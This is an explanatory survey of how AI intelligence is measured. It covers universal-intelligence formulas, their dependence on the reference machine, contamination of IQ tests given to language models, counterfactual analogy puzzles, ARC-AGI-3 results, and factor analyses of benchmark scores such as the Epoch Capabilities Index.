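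AIQ(π) = (1/N) Σ V(π, pᵢ),

where p₁ to p_N are the sampled programs and V is now the reward that the agent actually earned.

They wrote the environments in BF, a tiny programming language with eight symbols, plus an extra instruction that produces a random symbol. They discarded any program that took more than 1,000 computing steps to respond, including programs that never stop. They ran each program twice, once with its rewards reversed, so that an agent that acts at random has an AIQ of zero. The scale has no equivalent of an IQ of 100, the human average.

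| Agent, lowest score first | How it chooses |
|---|---|
| Random | at random |
| Freq | mostly takes the action with the best average reward, ignoring observations |
| Q(0) | learns what each action is worth in each situation |
| Q(λ) | as Q(0), but also gives credit to earlier actions |
| HLQ(λ) | as Q(λ), but adjusts its own learning rate |
| MC-AIXI | builds a model of the environment and plans by simulation; an approximation of AIXI |

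This order comes from trials of 100,000 steps, and it depends partly on trial length. In shorter trials, all the learning agents scored lower and MC-AIXI lost its lead, because its complex model takes a long time to learn. Legg and Veness used 10,000 samples per test, but fewer for MC-AIXI because it runs so slowly.

Legg and Veness had expected the order in the table, and they take it as a sign that the test behaves sensibly. The match is encouraging, but MC-AIXI's first place is weaker evidence than it looks, because its designers modelled it on the agent that by definition gets the highest possible score.

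Dobrev (2018), in *The IQ of Artificial Intelligence*, makes a similar distinction between a "Global IQ", an average over too many artificial worlds to calculate, and a "Local IQ", calculated from a sample of them. Dobrev counts a program as AI if its IQ is above 0.7, but admits that this threshold is arbitrary and would move it if it turned out to be far from the human level, so interpreting the score still requires a comparison with people.

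### How the programming language changes the ranking

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in, which is called the reference machine in this theory. Legg and Veness give the example of Lisp, a language built around lists, where environments made of lists have short programs and so get more weight. In Prolog, a language built around logic, environments with logical rules would get more weight.

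In the invented example below, two agents face three environments, with program lengths for a list-based machine and a logic-based one.

| Environment | Length and weight, list machine | Length and weight, logic machine | Reward, agent A | Reward, agent B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting a list | 2 bits, 1/4 | 4 bits, 1/16 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Applying a rule | 4 bits, 1/16 | 2 bits, 1/4 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
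| Crossing a maze | 5 bits, 1/32 | 5 bits, 1/32 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

On the list machine, agent A scores 0.9 ÷ 4 + 0.3 ÷ 16 + 0.5 ÷ 32 = 0.26, and agent B scores 0.17. On the logic machine, A drops to 0.15 and B rises to 0.24, even though neither agent behaves differently in any of the three environments.

Switching machines can change the weights only by a limited amount. A translation program of fixed length lets one machine run the other's programs, so no environment's complexity can change by more than that length. Even if the translator is only 10 bits long, though, a weight can change by a factor of 1,024. Legg and Hutter acknowledge that rankings can change with the machine, but they expect the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents if the machines are simple.

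Eight years later, *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) showed how large the effect can be. It describes an environment where one first action brings the full reward for ever and the other brings nothing for ever, and gives that environment 99.9% of the weight, which the theory allows. Every agent that starts with the right action then scores above 0.999, and every other agent scores below 0.001. Making AIXI's first action the losing one is enough to put it at the bottom. In a related construction, the environment punishes any departure from a chosen pattern of behaviour, and an agent that does nothing can come arbitrarily close to the top score. Leike and Hutter conclude that the score is "entirely subjective".

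The natural reply is that nobody would choose such a machine, which is how Legg and Veness answered an earlier version of the objection by Bill Hibbard. BF was the first and only machine they tried, and it gave sensible results. The results stayed much the same when they changed the number of symbols or swapped the order of observation and reward. They accept that this is a single data point, and small changes to BF reveal little about a machine with a quite different design.

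It is also hard to say what makes a machine natural. Leike and Hutter discuss Markus Müller's attempt to answer this mathematically. He let machines simulate one another, with short translators more likely than long ones, and looked for a stable long-run distribution, but none exists. Another idea is to accept only machines with short translators to and from a trusted machine, but someone still has to choose the trusted machine. This check might also miss many rigged machines, because one that leaves ordinary environments about a thousandth of the weight needs only about ten extra bits to run ordinary programs.

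Legg and Hutter had suggested letting agents practise on sample environments before the test. An agent as capable as AIXI could then learn which first action to avoid, which makes the rigged example much weaker. Practice would not settle the comparison between agents A and B if each had already learned all it could. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) accepts that scores depend on the choice of weights and makes that choice part of the definition. This seems the most honest solution. The 2015 result concerns the worst case, and rankings on a sensible machine may still be informative, but a score needs to be reported with the machine used to calculate it.

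### A test for apes, robots and programs

José Hernández-Orallo tried a mathematical scale before Legg and Hutter did. His C-test, from the late 1990s, consists of letter series whose difficulty is calculated. The series a, d, g, j (next letter m) has a complexity of 9, and a, a, z, c, y, e, x (next letter g) has a complexity of 12. People's C-test results correlated highly with their scores on an ordinary IQ test. But the small program of 2003 showed that the C-test has the same weakness as human IQ tests.

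Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010), in *Measuring universal intelligence*, therefore proposed an interactive test meant for any animal or machine, however fast or slow. They called it an anytime test because the examiner can stop it at any moment and still get a score, which becomes more accurate the longer the test runs. The test uses rewards, which for an ape might be no fruit, one piece or two.

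They built on Legg and Hutter's formula but found serious faults in it. They estimated that about 95% of the weight goes to roughly the 16 simplest environments, so the score hardly reflects performance on anything difficult. High complexity also doesn't guarantee difficulty. The complicated part of an environment may be reachable only through one exact sequence of 20 two-way choices, which an agent choosing at random would find about once in a million attempts.

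Their measure of complexity is the length of the environment's program plus the logarithm of its slowest response time. With logarithms to base 2, a 20-bit program that takes up to 1,024 steps to respond has a complexity of 30. Unlike K, this measure is computable if the test has a fixed number of steps. Rewards range from −1 to 1, and a random agent has to average zero in every environment. The test also adapts the difficulty of its environments to the level of whoever is taking it.

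Hernández-Orallo and Dowe also require that the agent's actions can affect its rewards at every point. This excludes the all-or-nothing environment that Leike and Hutter later used. It doesn't fully solve the problem, because an environment could meet the requirement with tiny differences in reward while giving almost no reward after a wrong first move. The choice of machine remains part of the definition, though Hernández-Orallo and Dowe expect it to matter less as the number of environments and steps grows.

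People have taken a related test, which a group including both researchers built from very small environments. Legg and Veness report that people did no better on it than basic Q-learning, the method behind the Q agents in the table. They suspect the environments had a simple random structure that suits algorithms. Whatever the cause, a test on which people score no higher than such a simple method misses most of what people mean by intelligence.

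### A quotient measured as a volume

*The Artificial Intelligence Quotient (AIQ)* (Pereyda and Holder, 2025) uses the same abbreviation for a different measure. This measure starts from existing tests instead of random programs, and is meant to stop a benchmark from counting near-identical tests several times.

They first measure each test's complexity by training many randomly designed neural networks on it, finding the smallest network that reaches each level of performance, and adding up those networks' sizes. To measure how different two tests are, they mix them in varying proportions and train a network on each mixture. If performance on the mixtures differs a lot from a weighted average of performance on the two tests alone, they treat the tests as very different.

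Each test then becomes a point in space. Its distance from the origin is its complexity, and its direction depends on how it differs from the other tests. That distance is multiplied by the AI system's performance on the test, from 0 to 1. The AIQ is the volume of the shape enclosed by the resulting points and the origin.

With two completely different tests of complexity 4 and 3, the shape is a right-angled triangle, and a perfect system scores ½ × 4 × 3 = 6. A system that gets half marks on both tests scores ½ × 2 × 1.5 = 1.5. A system that gets full marks on the first test and nothing on the second scores zero, although its average mark is also 50%. The measure therefore heavily favours breadth, and adding a copy of an existing test adds no volume.

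Pereyda and Holder tried it on four image classification tasks and two versions of a task that involves balancing a pole on a cart. They call most of these tasks trivial for modern AI, and the six together covered only about two dimensions. They also compared five systems on three variants of the pole task. The baseline system had the lowest average score but did not rank last by AIQ. This shows that the formula can change a ranking, but three similar tests are too few to show that the new ranking is better.

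The method has no human norm, but its pool of small neural networks serves a similar purpose. A test counts as complex if those networks need to be large to solve it. Pereyda and Holder acknowledge that a different pool could change the distances between tests. As with a norm sample of models, someone has to choose which networks to include.

### What stands in the way of testing language models

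None of these works gives a score for a current language model. Most appeared before chatbots, and Pereyda and Holder leave large models to future work, partly because of the computing required. Their own project used about 950,000 hours of computing on much smaller systems. A set of 100 tests also forms 4,950 pairs, each needing training runs at several mixtures, so they propose measuring only some of the pairs.

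Cost is also a problem for Legg and Veness's test. Running 10,000 programs for 100,000 steps each requires a billion decisions. At a tenth of a cent per decision, testing one language model would cost a million dollars. A tester could use 100 programs instead, but the margin of error would be about ten times as wide.

A tester would also have to decide whether the model may write and run code. A model that can program could write a Q-learning agent in its first few steps and let that agent play the remaining steps. The model would deserve full credit under Legg and Hutter's definition, because they count only results and would accept even a gigantic table of stored answers. The same model without code would probably get a lower score, so the AIQ would partly measure the tools the tester allowed.

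The environments are also unlike the tasks people use language models for. Legg and Veness examined some of their BF programs and found many of those with about 30 symbols "quite incomprehensible". A model's knowledge of law or medicine would be useless there. Dobrev would see this as a strength because he wants to measure intellect without education, but it is a weakness for a buyer, since much of a language model's value comes from what it learned in training. Legg and Veness suggest a reference machine that resembles the real world, with three-dimensional space and elementary physics, which would make the score more relevant. Such a machine is far harder to build, and its designers would have to decide which parts of the world to include.

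## Do the models work the puzzles out or recognise them?

Many IQ test questions follow a few standard types, although test takers are supposed to work out the answers. *A computer program capable of passing I.Q. tests* (Sanghi and Dowe, 2003) describes a 960-line program that takes advantage of these types. Dowe later cited the program in arguing against IQ tests for machines.

The program searched each question for keywords. If it found "what" or "which" together with "number" or "sequence", for example, it treated the question as a number series. It then tried the patterns that test writers use most, such as adding a fixed amount, multiplying by a fixed amount or taking powers. To fill the gap in "wi..nt", it searched its word list for letters that could end one word and begin another (here "se", for "wise" and "sent"). The program could attempt three of the nine common question types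 that Sanghi and Dowe listed.

Sanghi and Dowe retyped most of the questions into a form the program could read, and they credited it with random guesses on the other question types.

The program's IQ averaged 96 across 12 tests and ranged from 59 to 112.5. It averaged about 106 on the eight tests by the psychologist Hans Eysenck and about 78 on the other four, which all came from websites. It did well on tests with many series and calculations and badly on those that relied on general knowledge and language.

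A program can get an ordinary IQ score without having general ability. Nobody programs language models with a rule for each type of question, so they may get their scores differently. But a model trained on much of the internet could learn both the standard patterns and the answers to particular puzzles.

### A test kept off the internet

Researchers call it contamination when test questions or their answers are in a model's training data. The Mensa Norway test is an obvious candidate for contamination because anyone can open it online, copy the puzzles and discuss the answers.

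Most models make their mistakes near the end of the test. This suggests that they had not memorised the answers, because a memorised answer would help as much with item 33 as with item 1. That argument doesn't apply to the two models that get everything right.

TrackingAI's private test addresses the problem more directly because Lott keeps its questions off the internet. ETtoday explains that this makes them less likely to have been in a model's training data. Models have scored lower on the private test than on the public one.

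| Model | Public test | Private test | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95 | 64 | 31 |
| o3 | 136 | 116 | 20 |
| Grok 4 | 136 | 126 | 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 145 | 136 | 9 |

The scores for GPT-4o come from CryptoSlate and Grok 4's 126 from IBTimes UK's *Grok-4 Hits 126 IQ and Challenges Gemini 3 Pro*.

Memory may not explain all of o3's 20-point gap. The private test may be harder, as CryptoSlate describes it, and the conversion to IQ points may differ between the two tests.

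Giving both tests to the same group of people would help separate these explanations. If people who score 120 on the public test average 108 on the private one, differences between the tests would probably account for 12 of the 20 points in o3's gap, leaving at most eight for contamination. Without such a comparison, the gap is only a rough upper limit on how many points contamination added, and if the private test is easier, contamination could have added more than the gap.

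It is also unclear why the gap has narrowed. Newer models may depend less on memory, but the public test has a ceiling of 151, which leaves the best models little room to score much higher on it than on the private test.

The 72-point rise in private scores from GPT-4o to GPT-5.6 is better evidence. If Lott used the same questions and the same conversion throughout, neither a difference in difficulty or norms nor answers posted online can explain that rise. ETtoday reports that GPT-5.6 was the first model to pass 130 on this test, with Claude Fable 5 next at 130. The best models of 2026 can evidently solve many puzzles whose answers they could not have found on the web.

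A company could in principle keep the private test's questions, because Lott has to send them to its servers to test its models. A new question can also be of a familiar type. Someone who has practised hundreds of matrix items knows to check for rotation, addition and alternating colours, and a model could learn the same habits from practice puzzles. So the private test can show that a model hasn't memorised the answers, but not how it would cope with a kind of puzzle it had never practised.

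### Familiar puzzles with a new alphabet

Researchers can test for this kind of dependence by changing how a puzzle looks while keeping its rule. Much of this research uses letter strings. If "a b c d" becomes "a b c e", what does "i j k l" become? Most people answer "i j k m", because the last letter moves one step along the alphabet.

In 2023, the psychologists Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported that GPT-3 did better than the average of 57 undergraduates on most types of these puzzles. But because the normal alphabet appears throughout a model's training data, Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, invented alphabets with between 2 and 20 letters out of place. If b and u swap places, for example, and "a u c d" becomes "a u c e", then "q r s t" becomes "q r s b", because b now follows t. Someone who answers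 from habit will write "q r s u".

Lewis and Mitchell gave these puzzles to about 260 people and to GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. On the simpler puzzles, people did nearly as well as before, while the models did much worse. On more complex puzzles, both people and models did badly with any alphabet, so the contrast was weaker.

Lewis and Mitchell found something similar with number puzzles laid out in a grid, where the missing number is usually at the bottom right. When they moved the gap to a random position, the models' scores fell sharply but people's did not. But replacing the digits with symbols made little difference to either group's scores, which is hard to explain if the models were relying only on familiar material.

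Webb, Holyoak and Lu replied in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (2024) that the new alphabets test counting as well as analogy. A solver has to find each letter's position in an unfamiliar list, and language models were known to count badly. Webb and colleagues let GPT-4 write and run code, which it used to look up the positions. It then did about as well as people, while GPT-4 without code did significantly worse.

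This is a reasonable defence, but the comparison changed two things at once. Webb and colleagues told the version without code to give only the answer, while the version with code could reason at length first, which alone may have helped. Lewis and Mitchell had also found that the models could usually name the letter before or after a given one in the new alphabets, so trouble with counting is unlikely to fully explain their errors on the simplest puzzles.

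The models in that dispute are well out of date. Long, Xu and Parhi (2026), in *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models*, tested five newer models on 1,200 puzzles each in a completely shuffled alphabet. Half the puzzles used steps of one letter and half used steps of two.

| Model | Steps of one letter | Steps of two letters |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.2% | 97.3% |
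| Kimi-K3 | 90.5% | 85.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80.7% | 76.0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 64.3% | 62.7% |
| GLM-5.3 | 58.7% | 29.5% |

People in the earlier study by Webb and colleagues got 51.5% on the puzzles with steps of two. Four of the five models beat that, and GPT-5.4 made almost no mistakes. The old finding that language models fail these puzzles when the alphabet is unfamiliar no longer holds for the best models.

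The weaker models' scores still vary widely between kinds of puzzle. Qwen3.8-27B scored 62.7% overall but only 3% on one of the six kinds, the two-step puzzles that require correcting a wrong letter. Kimi-K3 scored 48% on those puzzles.

By 2026, contamination was possible here too. Long and colleagues used a single alphabet from a set of puzzles that had been public for more than two years, so a model could have trained on them even though researchers designed the test to prevent that. GPT-5.4 scored 89.3% on the one-step puzzles with little reasoning and 99.2% with a lot, which is some evidence against contamination, since a memorised answer shouldn't need much reasoning. Testers could largely remove the doubt by shuffling the alphabet again each time, since 26 letters can be arranged in about 4 × 10²⁶ ways.

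### ARC-AGI and learning from little practice

François Chollet, a French computer scientist, designed a different kind of test to address the problem of practice. He argues that skill alone is poor evidence of intelligence, because enough training or built-in knowledge can produce skill. If two players reach the same standard at a new game, one after ten rounds and the other after ten million, they are equally skilled, but the first learned far more from each round.

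Chollet therefore defines intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, which is roughly how much skill a system gains across a range of unfamiliar tasks, relative to the knowledge it started with and the experience it needed. The huge table of stored answers that Legg and Hutter would accept scores poorly on this definition, because all its success comes from what its makers put in.

The ARC-AGI tests apply this idea. Each task has its own rule and requires only basic knowledge, such as what counts as an object. The first two versions use the coloured grids that aiiq.org includes in its composite score. Models improved slowly on the first version for years. GPT-4o scored about 5% in 2024, and an early version of o3 reached 87.5% that December.

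ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the grids with small turn-based games without instructions. The player has to explore, work out what the controls do, guess the goal and plan how to reach it. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, first gave the games to about 500 members of the public. A model's score depends on how many actions it takes on each level compared with the median for the people who finished.

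GPT-6 Astra's results came out in September. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard setup and 99.9% with one that used OpenAI's own tools for managing long conversations. In the standard setup, the model must rely on the notes it chooses to write. OpenAI's version also preserves the model's earlier reasoning between turns.

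ARC Prize now reports both figures. The standard setup treats every company's model alike, so 62.7% is the better figure for comparing models. For a comparison with people, 99.9% seems fairer, because human players could also remember their thinking from a few turns earlier. Scores depend heavily on the settings, and the same model scored as low as 17.5% on the same games in the standard setup with low reasoning effort.

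With OpenAI's tools and the highest reasoning effort, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human median on 96% of levels, and about 52% fewer on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than AI even after models could finish the games. The human median is a demanding standard because it leaves out everyone who failed a level.

A test designed to resist practice went from release to a nearly perfect score in about six months. One explanation is that developers trained their models for it anyway. Some of the games are public, and a company could build thousands of similar ones for training. The efficiency measure would not detect this, because it counts only the actions a model takes during the test. Chollet's definition does take earlier experience into account, but nobody outside OpenAI knows how much relevant practice GPT-6 Astra had. People also bring earlier experience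 to the test, and many have played video games for years.

Memorised solutions don't help with a game whose rules are new, so practice of that kind can only raise the score by making the model better at working out new games. GPT-6 Astra kept notes in a shorthand it invented, recording where the objects were, what each control did and which moves to make next. That looks much more like working the game out than recognising it.

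The result is strong evidence that GPT-6 Astra can learn new puzzles of this sort quickly. It is much weaker evidence that the model can learn a job where the goal is vague and the rules keep changing, because the games are small, their rules involve no chance, and each has a fixed goal. ARC Prize calls the result a major milestone but says it is "not claiming that it is AGI", which it defines as a system that can learn any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person.

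### Easy questions, asked again and again

Google DeepMind's November test of simple everyday questions takes the opposite approach. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 questions, such as how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four, each with an original and three variants that change names, word order or the layout of a picture but require the same skill.

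Each model answered every question six times. The main score is the chance that it gets all four questions in a group right on four tries each, or 16 correct answers out of 16. If a model answers a question correctly c times out of six, the chance that four tries drawn from those six are all correct is

C(c, 4) ÷ C(6, 4),

where C(n, 4) is the number of ways to choose four things from n. The score for the group is the product of these chances for its four questions. Suppose that a model gets three of the questions right every time and the fourth right five times out of six. It has answered 23 of 24 correctly, or 96%, but its score for the group is only 5 ÷ 15, or 33%.

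| Model | Right on a single try | All 16 right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 85.7% | 49.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% |

GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 both have perfect records on the Mensa Norway test, but their scores on these easy questions are more than 30 points apart. Much of Fable's trouble is with pictures. It scored 30.5% on the question groups that test vision and 81.5% on those that test reasoning and language.

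These figures don't show that models are less consistent than people, because nobody has asked people the same questions repeatedly. Kelly and colleagues asked four people to answer each original question once, without tools, and 90.8% of the answers were correct, which is below the single-try scores of most leading models. If a person's mistakes were spread at random, someone who was right 90.8% of the time would get 16 in a row right only about 21% of the time. Real mistakes probably cluster on certain questions, which would make that figure higher.

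The choice of questions affects both the models' scores and the human score. Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one of a set of earlier models had got it wrong, so the test exaggerates how often models fail at everyday tasks. They also dropped a group of questions if fewer than three of the four people could answer its original question. This raised the human score, which was 80.3% before those groups were dropped.

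Small changes can still matter a great deal. In one group of spatial reasoning questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. The models got it wrong in 78 of 108 tries, compared with 11 wrong answers for the other three questions combined. In general, though, the variants were about as hard as the originals. This is to be expected, because the originals were also new and no model could have learned their answers beforehand.

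Models taking the test sometimes recognise a question instead of reading it. In about 8% of wrong answers, the model solved a well-known version of the puzzle or accepted a false premise. For example, it might give the textbook answer to a famous riddle even though the question had changed the detail the riddle depends on. Misread pictures caused far more of the wrong answers, at 73%. An AI judge assigned these causes and people only spot-checked them, but a second AI judge put the share of misread pictures at 72%.

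The 8% covers only the cases where recognition led to a wrong answer. A model that recognises a riddle in its usual form gets full marks, so the score doesn't show whether the model worked the answer out.

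## Is there one general ability behind AI scores?

A single number can describe a model well only if different abilities mostly go together, as they do across AI models. A model that beats another at mathematics usually beats it at programming and general knowledge too, and this pattern is stronger than it is among people. The cause is less clear, because newer and larger models are better at nearly everything, which alone could make all the scores rise together.

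### How factor analysis works on models

Researchers apply Spearman's approach to a table with one row per model and one column per benchmark.

1. They rescale each column to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so that a benchmark with widely spread scores doesn't count for more than the others.
2. They calculate the correlation between every pair of columns.
3. They find the weighted sum of the columns that captures as much as possible of the variation between models. This is the first principal component. A second component captures as much as possible of what is left, and so on.
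4. They run the same steps on random numbers and keep only the components that are larger than the random ones.

Strictly speaking, this is principal component analysis. In factor analysis, researchers also assume that part of each score is specific to its test and try to explain only the part the tests share.

With k benchmarks and an average correlation of r, the first component accounts for at least

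(1 + (k − 1)r) ÷ k

of the variation. Five benchmarks with an average correlation of 0.5 give at least 60%, and 27 benchmarks with the same average give at least 52%. Even five unrelated benchmarks give at least 20%. A high percentage from a short list of tests is therefore less impressive than it looks.

### From three factors to one

*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023), an early study of 29 models on 27 tasks, found three factors instead of one general ability. The researchers interpreted these as comprehension, core language modelling (predicting the next word of a text) and reasoning, which accounted for 33%, 31% and 17% of the variation in results. The statistical fit was poor, as they expected with so few models, but a second method produced much the same three groups.

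That conclusion depends partly on the method. Burnell and colleagues rotated their factors, a standard step that spreads the variation over several factors to make each one easier to interpret. They also let the factors correlate, and the correlations ranged from 0.22 to 0.51. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56, so by the formula above a single component would account for at least 58% of the variation. The same data are compatible with one broad ability and three narrower ones beneath it, much like the hierarchy psychologists describe in people.

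Their better evidence against a single ability comes from training. Models trained to follow instructions tended to score higher on the reasoning factor (a correlation of 0.44) and lower on language modelling (−0.50). If models had only one ability, training that improved it should have raised every score. But with only 29 models, both correlations have wide margins of error.

Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, used a much larger sample. They started with 3,862 models from a public leaderboard and removed near-copies, leaving 591. On 12 tests of reasoning, reading, mathematics and specialist knowledge, every correlation between tests was positive. The average was 0.73, while the usual average for people is 0.45 to 0.50. Their general factor accounted for 66% of the variation in scores, compared with 40% to 50% in people.

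Some of this difference comes from the tests. Half of them had 300 items or more, and long tests contain less random error, which raises correlations. On the six shortest tests the average correlation was 0.63, which is still higher than in people. None of the tests measured spatial ability, and the three sets of specialist knowledge questions correlated at 0.98 or 0.99, so they were practically one test. But the verbal subtests of the Wechsler scales are also rather alike, and they correlate at only 0.55 to 0.60 in people. The general factor is probably stronger in models than in people, but by less than the headline figures suggest.

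Ilić and Gignac had also expected to find four narrower abilities taken from a theory of human intelligence. Their analysis with those four produced no usable solution, and a model with only one factor fitted the data poorly. They got an acceptable fit with a general factor, one narrower factor that combined reading with knowledge, and adjustments for three pairs of tests that were unusually alike. They made some of these choices after seeing the data, so the general factor is better supported than the rest of the model.

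In newer analyses, one dimension dominates. Haznitrama and colleagues found a single factor in results from Artificial Analysis, and every benchmark was strongly related to it, with loadings above 0.76. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) analysed major releases from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

| Study | Models | Tests | Method | Share of the largest factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
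| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | three rotated factors | 33% |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | a general and a narrower factor | 66% |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | one factor | 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | principal components | 90% |

These percentages are hard to compare because the methods differ, and the highest comes from the shortest list of tests. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) reports that the first factor explains almost 70% of the variance in another collection of results, with up to three components larger than chance would produce. Nobody has found a set of benchmarks on which models' abilities are unrelated, but several studies find differences in models' scores that the general factor doesn't explain.

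### Bigger and newer models

Suppose a researcher measures the height, vocabulary and running speed of children aged five to fifteen. All three increase with age, so they correlate strongly, even though tall ten-year-olds don't know many more words than short ones. Psychologists avoid this problem by comparing people of about the same age. Most studies of AI models instead combine systems from different years, as well as small and large models from the same year.

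Epoch AI warns about this in its own comparison of benchmarks. One of its data sets runs from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and models so far apart will rank in the same order on almost any test. The median rank correlation between benchmarks was 0.79 within a subject area and 0.68 across areas, so a benchmark's subject makes little difference to which models do well on it.

Researchers can estimate how much of a correlation is due to release date. If two benchmarks correlate at r, and their correlations with date are a and b, the correlation that remains among models of the same date is

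(r − ab) ÷ √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)).

If all three correlations are 0.8, for example, the remaining one is (0.8 − 0.64) ÷ 0.36, or about 0.44.

Krakauer made this kind of correction for the 19 models. He fitted a straight line to the scores on each benchmark over time and analysed how far each model was above or below the line. Release date accounted for 47% to 72% of the variation in scores, depending on the benchmark. After he removed the trend, all ten correlations were still positive, averaging 0.71, and the first component's share fell from 90% to 77%.

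*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) corrected instead for model size, measured by the number of parameters (the adjustable values in a model). On 19 tasks from a public leaderboard, this correction lowered the average correlation from 0.64 to 0.48 and the first component's share of the variation from about 62% to 49%.

So a good deal remains after either correction, but each accounts for only one cause, release date or model size. Two models released in the same month can differ a hundredfold in size, and two models of the same size can be released years apart. Training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, would be a better control than parameter count because it also reflects the amount of training data. Neither study held it constant, and many leading developers keep the figure secret.

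A straight line is also a crude correction for date. Epoch AI finds that the best reasoning models (o1 and its successors) have improved by 14 points a year on its index, compared with 6 for other models. If progress sped up partway through the period, all the benchmarks will deviate from their straight lines in the same way, and the 77% will still include some of the effect of date.

Kearns goes further and argues that the dominant factor is largely a stand-in for size. The evidence for this is weaker, as size accounted for only 47% of the variation in that factor. Kearns's own statistical model includes size and also replaces the straight-line relationship between ability and score with an S-shaped curve. In this model, the dominant factor splits into two of similar importance, with 41% and 36% of the variation that the tests share. A version with the curve but without size gives nearly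 the same split, 41% and 37%, so the curve seems to be the main reason for the split.

Krakauer's title refers to a possible fall in the general factor. The first component accounted for 92% of the variation among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, 80% among the next seven, and 64% among four released after reasoning models appeared in September 2024. This could mean that models have begun to specialise, but, as Krakauer acknowledges, four models are far too few to tell.

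He also reports that once he removed the general factor, seven of the ten correlations turned negative and the average fell to −0.24. He takes this as a sign of underlying specialised abilities, but an average of that size is nearly unavoidable. When five tests count almost equally towards a component, removing it leaves remainders that must almost cancel out for each model, so the average correlation has to be about −0.25. The individual correlations are more interesting, because competition mathematics still correlated with hard science questions (0.59), and school arithmetic with short programming tasks (0.53).

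### One factor, many possible causes

As with people, a general factor in AI scores would not show that a single mechanism is behind them, even if the factor survived every correction. The models in these tables learned from much the same web text, most share the same basic design, and their developers watch the same benchmarks. *The Catastrophic Paradox of Human Cognitive Frameworks in Large Language Model Evaluation*, a 2025 paper, attributes any general factor in language models to causes like these, including correlations in the training data. It presents this as a theorem but does not measure how much each cause contributes.

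Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, from late 2025, describes two possible explanations. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability controls performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who improves that ability improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on all of them at once because customers want models that can do many things. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds.

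The difference matters for anyone who relies on a single score. In the deep world, a model with a high score should also do well at tasks that nobody trained it for. In the contingent world, it will do well at the kinds of tasks its developer worked on, and the score is a poor guide to how it will do at others.

In Epoch AI's analysis, the first component accounted for about half the variation in scores, less than in most of the other studies. Epoch AI then looked for evidence in the variation that remained. A second component was on the borderline of what random data would produce. Models scored high on it if they were good at tasks such as operating a computer or simulated office work, and low if they were better at understanding video and at very hard mathematics. The component is called "Claudiness" because the five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, while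 the five lowest were from OpenAI.

This fits the contingent explanation, since Anthropic had concentrated on programming and multi-step work, and its models did not become exceptional at mathematics as a by-product. Epoch AI considers it only slight evidence, because the component was barely significant and the analysts had to estimate many missing results using the results of similar models. A better test would be whether performance on a very unusual task also correlates with general ability. That is hard to arrange because outsiders don't know what the models saw in training, so they can't tell which tasks are unusual for a model.

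### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Despite these doubts, one dimension summarises benchmark results well enough to be useful. The Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, is built on it. Epoch AI's *Overview* describes a single scale that combines 41 benchmarks, using a method explained in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). The method adapts item response theory, which examiners use to compare students who took different tests. The central formula is

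expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α(C − D))).

C is the model's ability, which becomes its ECI. D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is its slope, or how quickly scores rise with ability. A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%.

Epoch AI estimates all three quantities at once from the benchmark results. This works because many models have taken more than one benchmark. Suppose models A and B score 60% and 80% on an easy benchmark, and B and C score 20% and 50% on a hard one. A and C have no benchmark in common, but B outscored A and C outscored B, so C must rank above A.

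The Epoch AI documentation compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes. The slope is 0.08 for WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, and 0.21 for ARC-AGI. The last two rows below apply the same formula to higher scores.

| ECI | Expected score on WeirdML | Expected score on ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |
| 164 | 82% | 98% |
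| 166 | 84% | 99% |

ARC-AGI separates models well around 145 on Epoch AI's scale but barely separates them above 160, where models get almost every answer right. Although the scale has no maximum, Epoch AI therefore has to keep adding harder benchmarks.

### Why 166 is not an IQ

In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra had the highest ECI, at 166. This score doesn't show how the model compares with people, because no people took part in setting the ECI scale. An IQ of 166, by contrast, is 4.4 standard deviations above the average, a level that about one person in 185,000 exceeds.

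Epoch AI fixed the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150. Any other two numbers would have worked. If Epoch AI had chosen 0 and 100, GPT-6 Astra would score 180, and every prediction about benchmarks would be the same. MPT-30B and LLaMA-13B, two fairly weak models from 2023, happen to score 100, but that number is not an average of anything. GPT-4 scores 126, and the weakest model listed scores 54.

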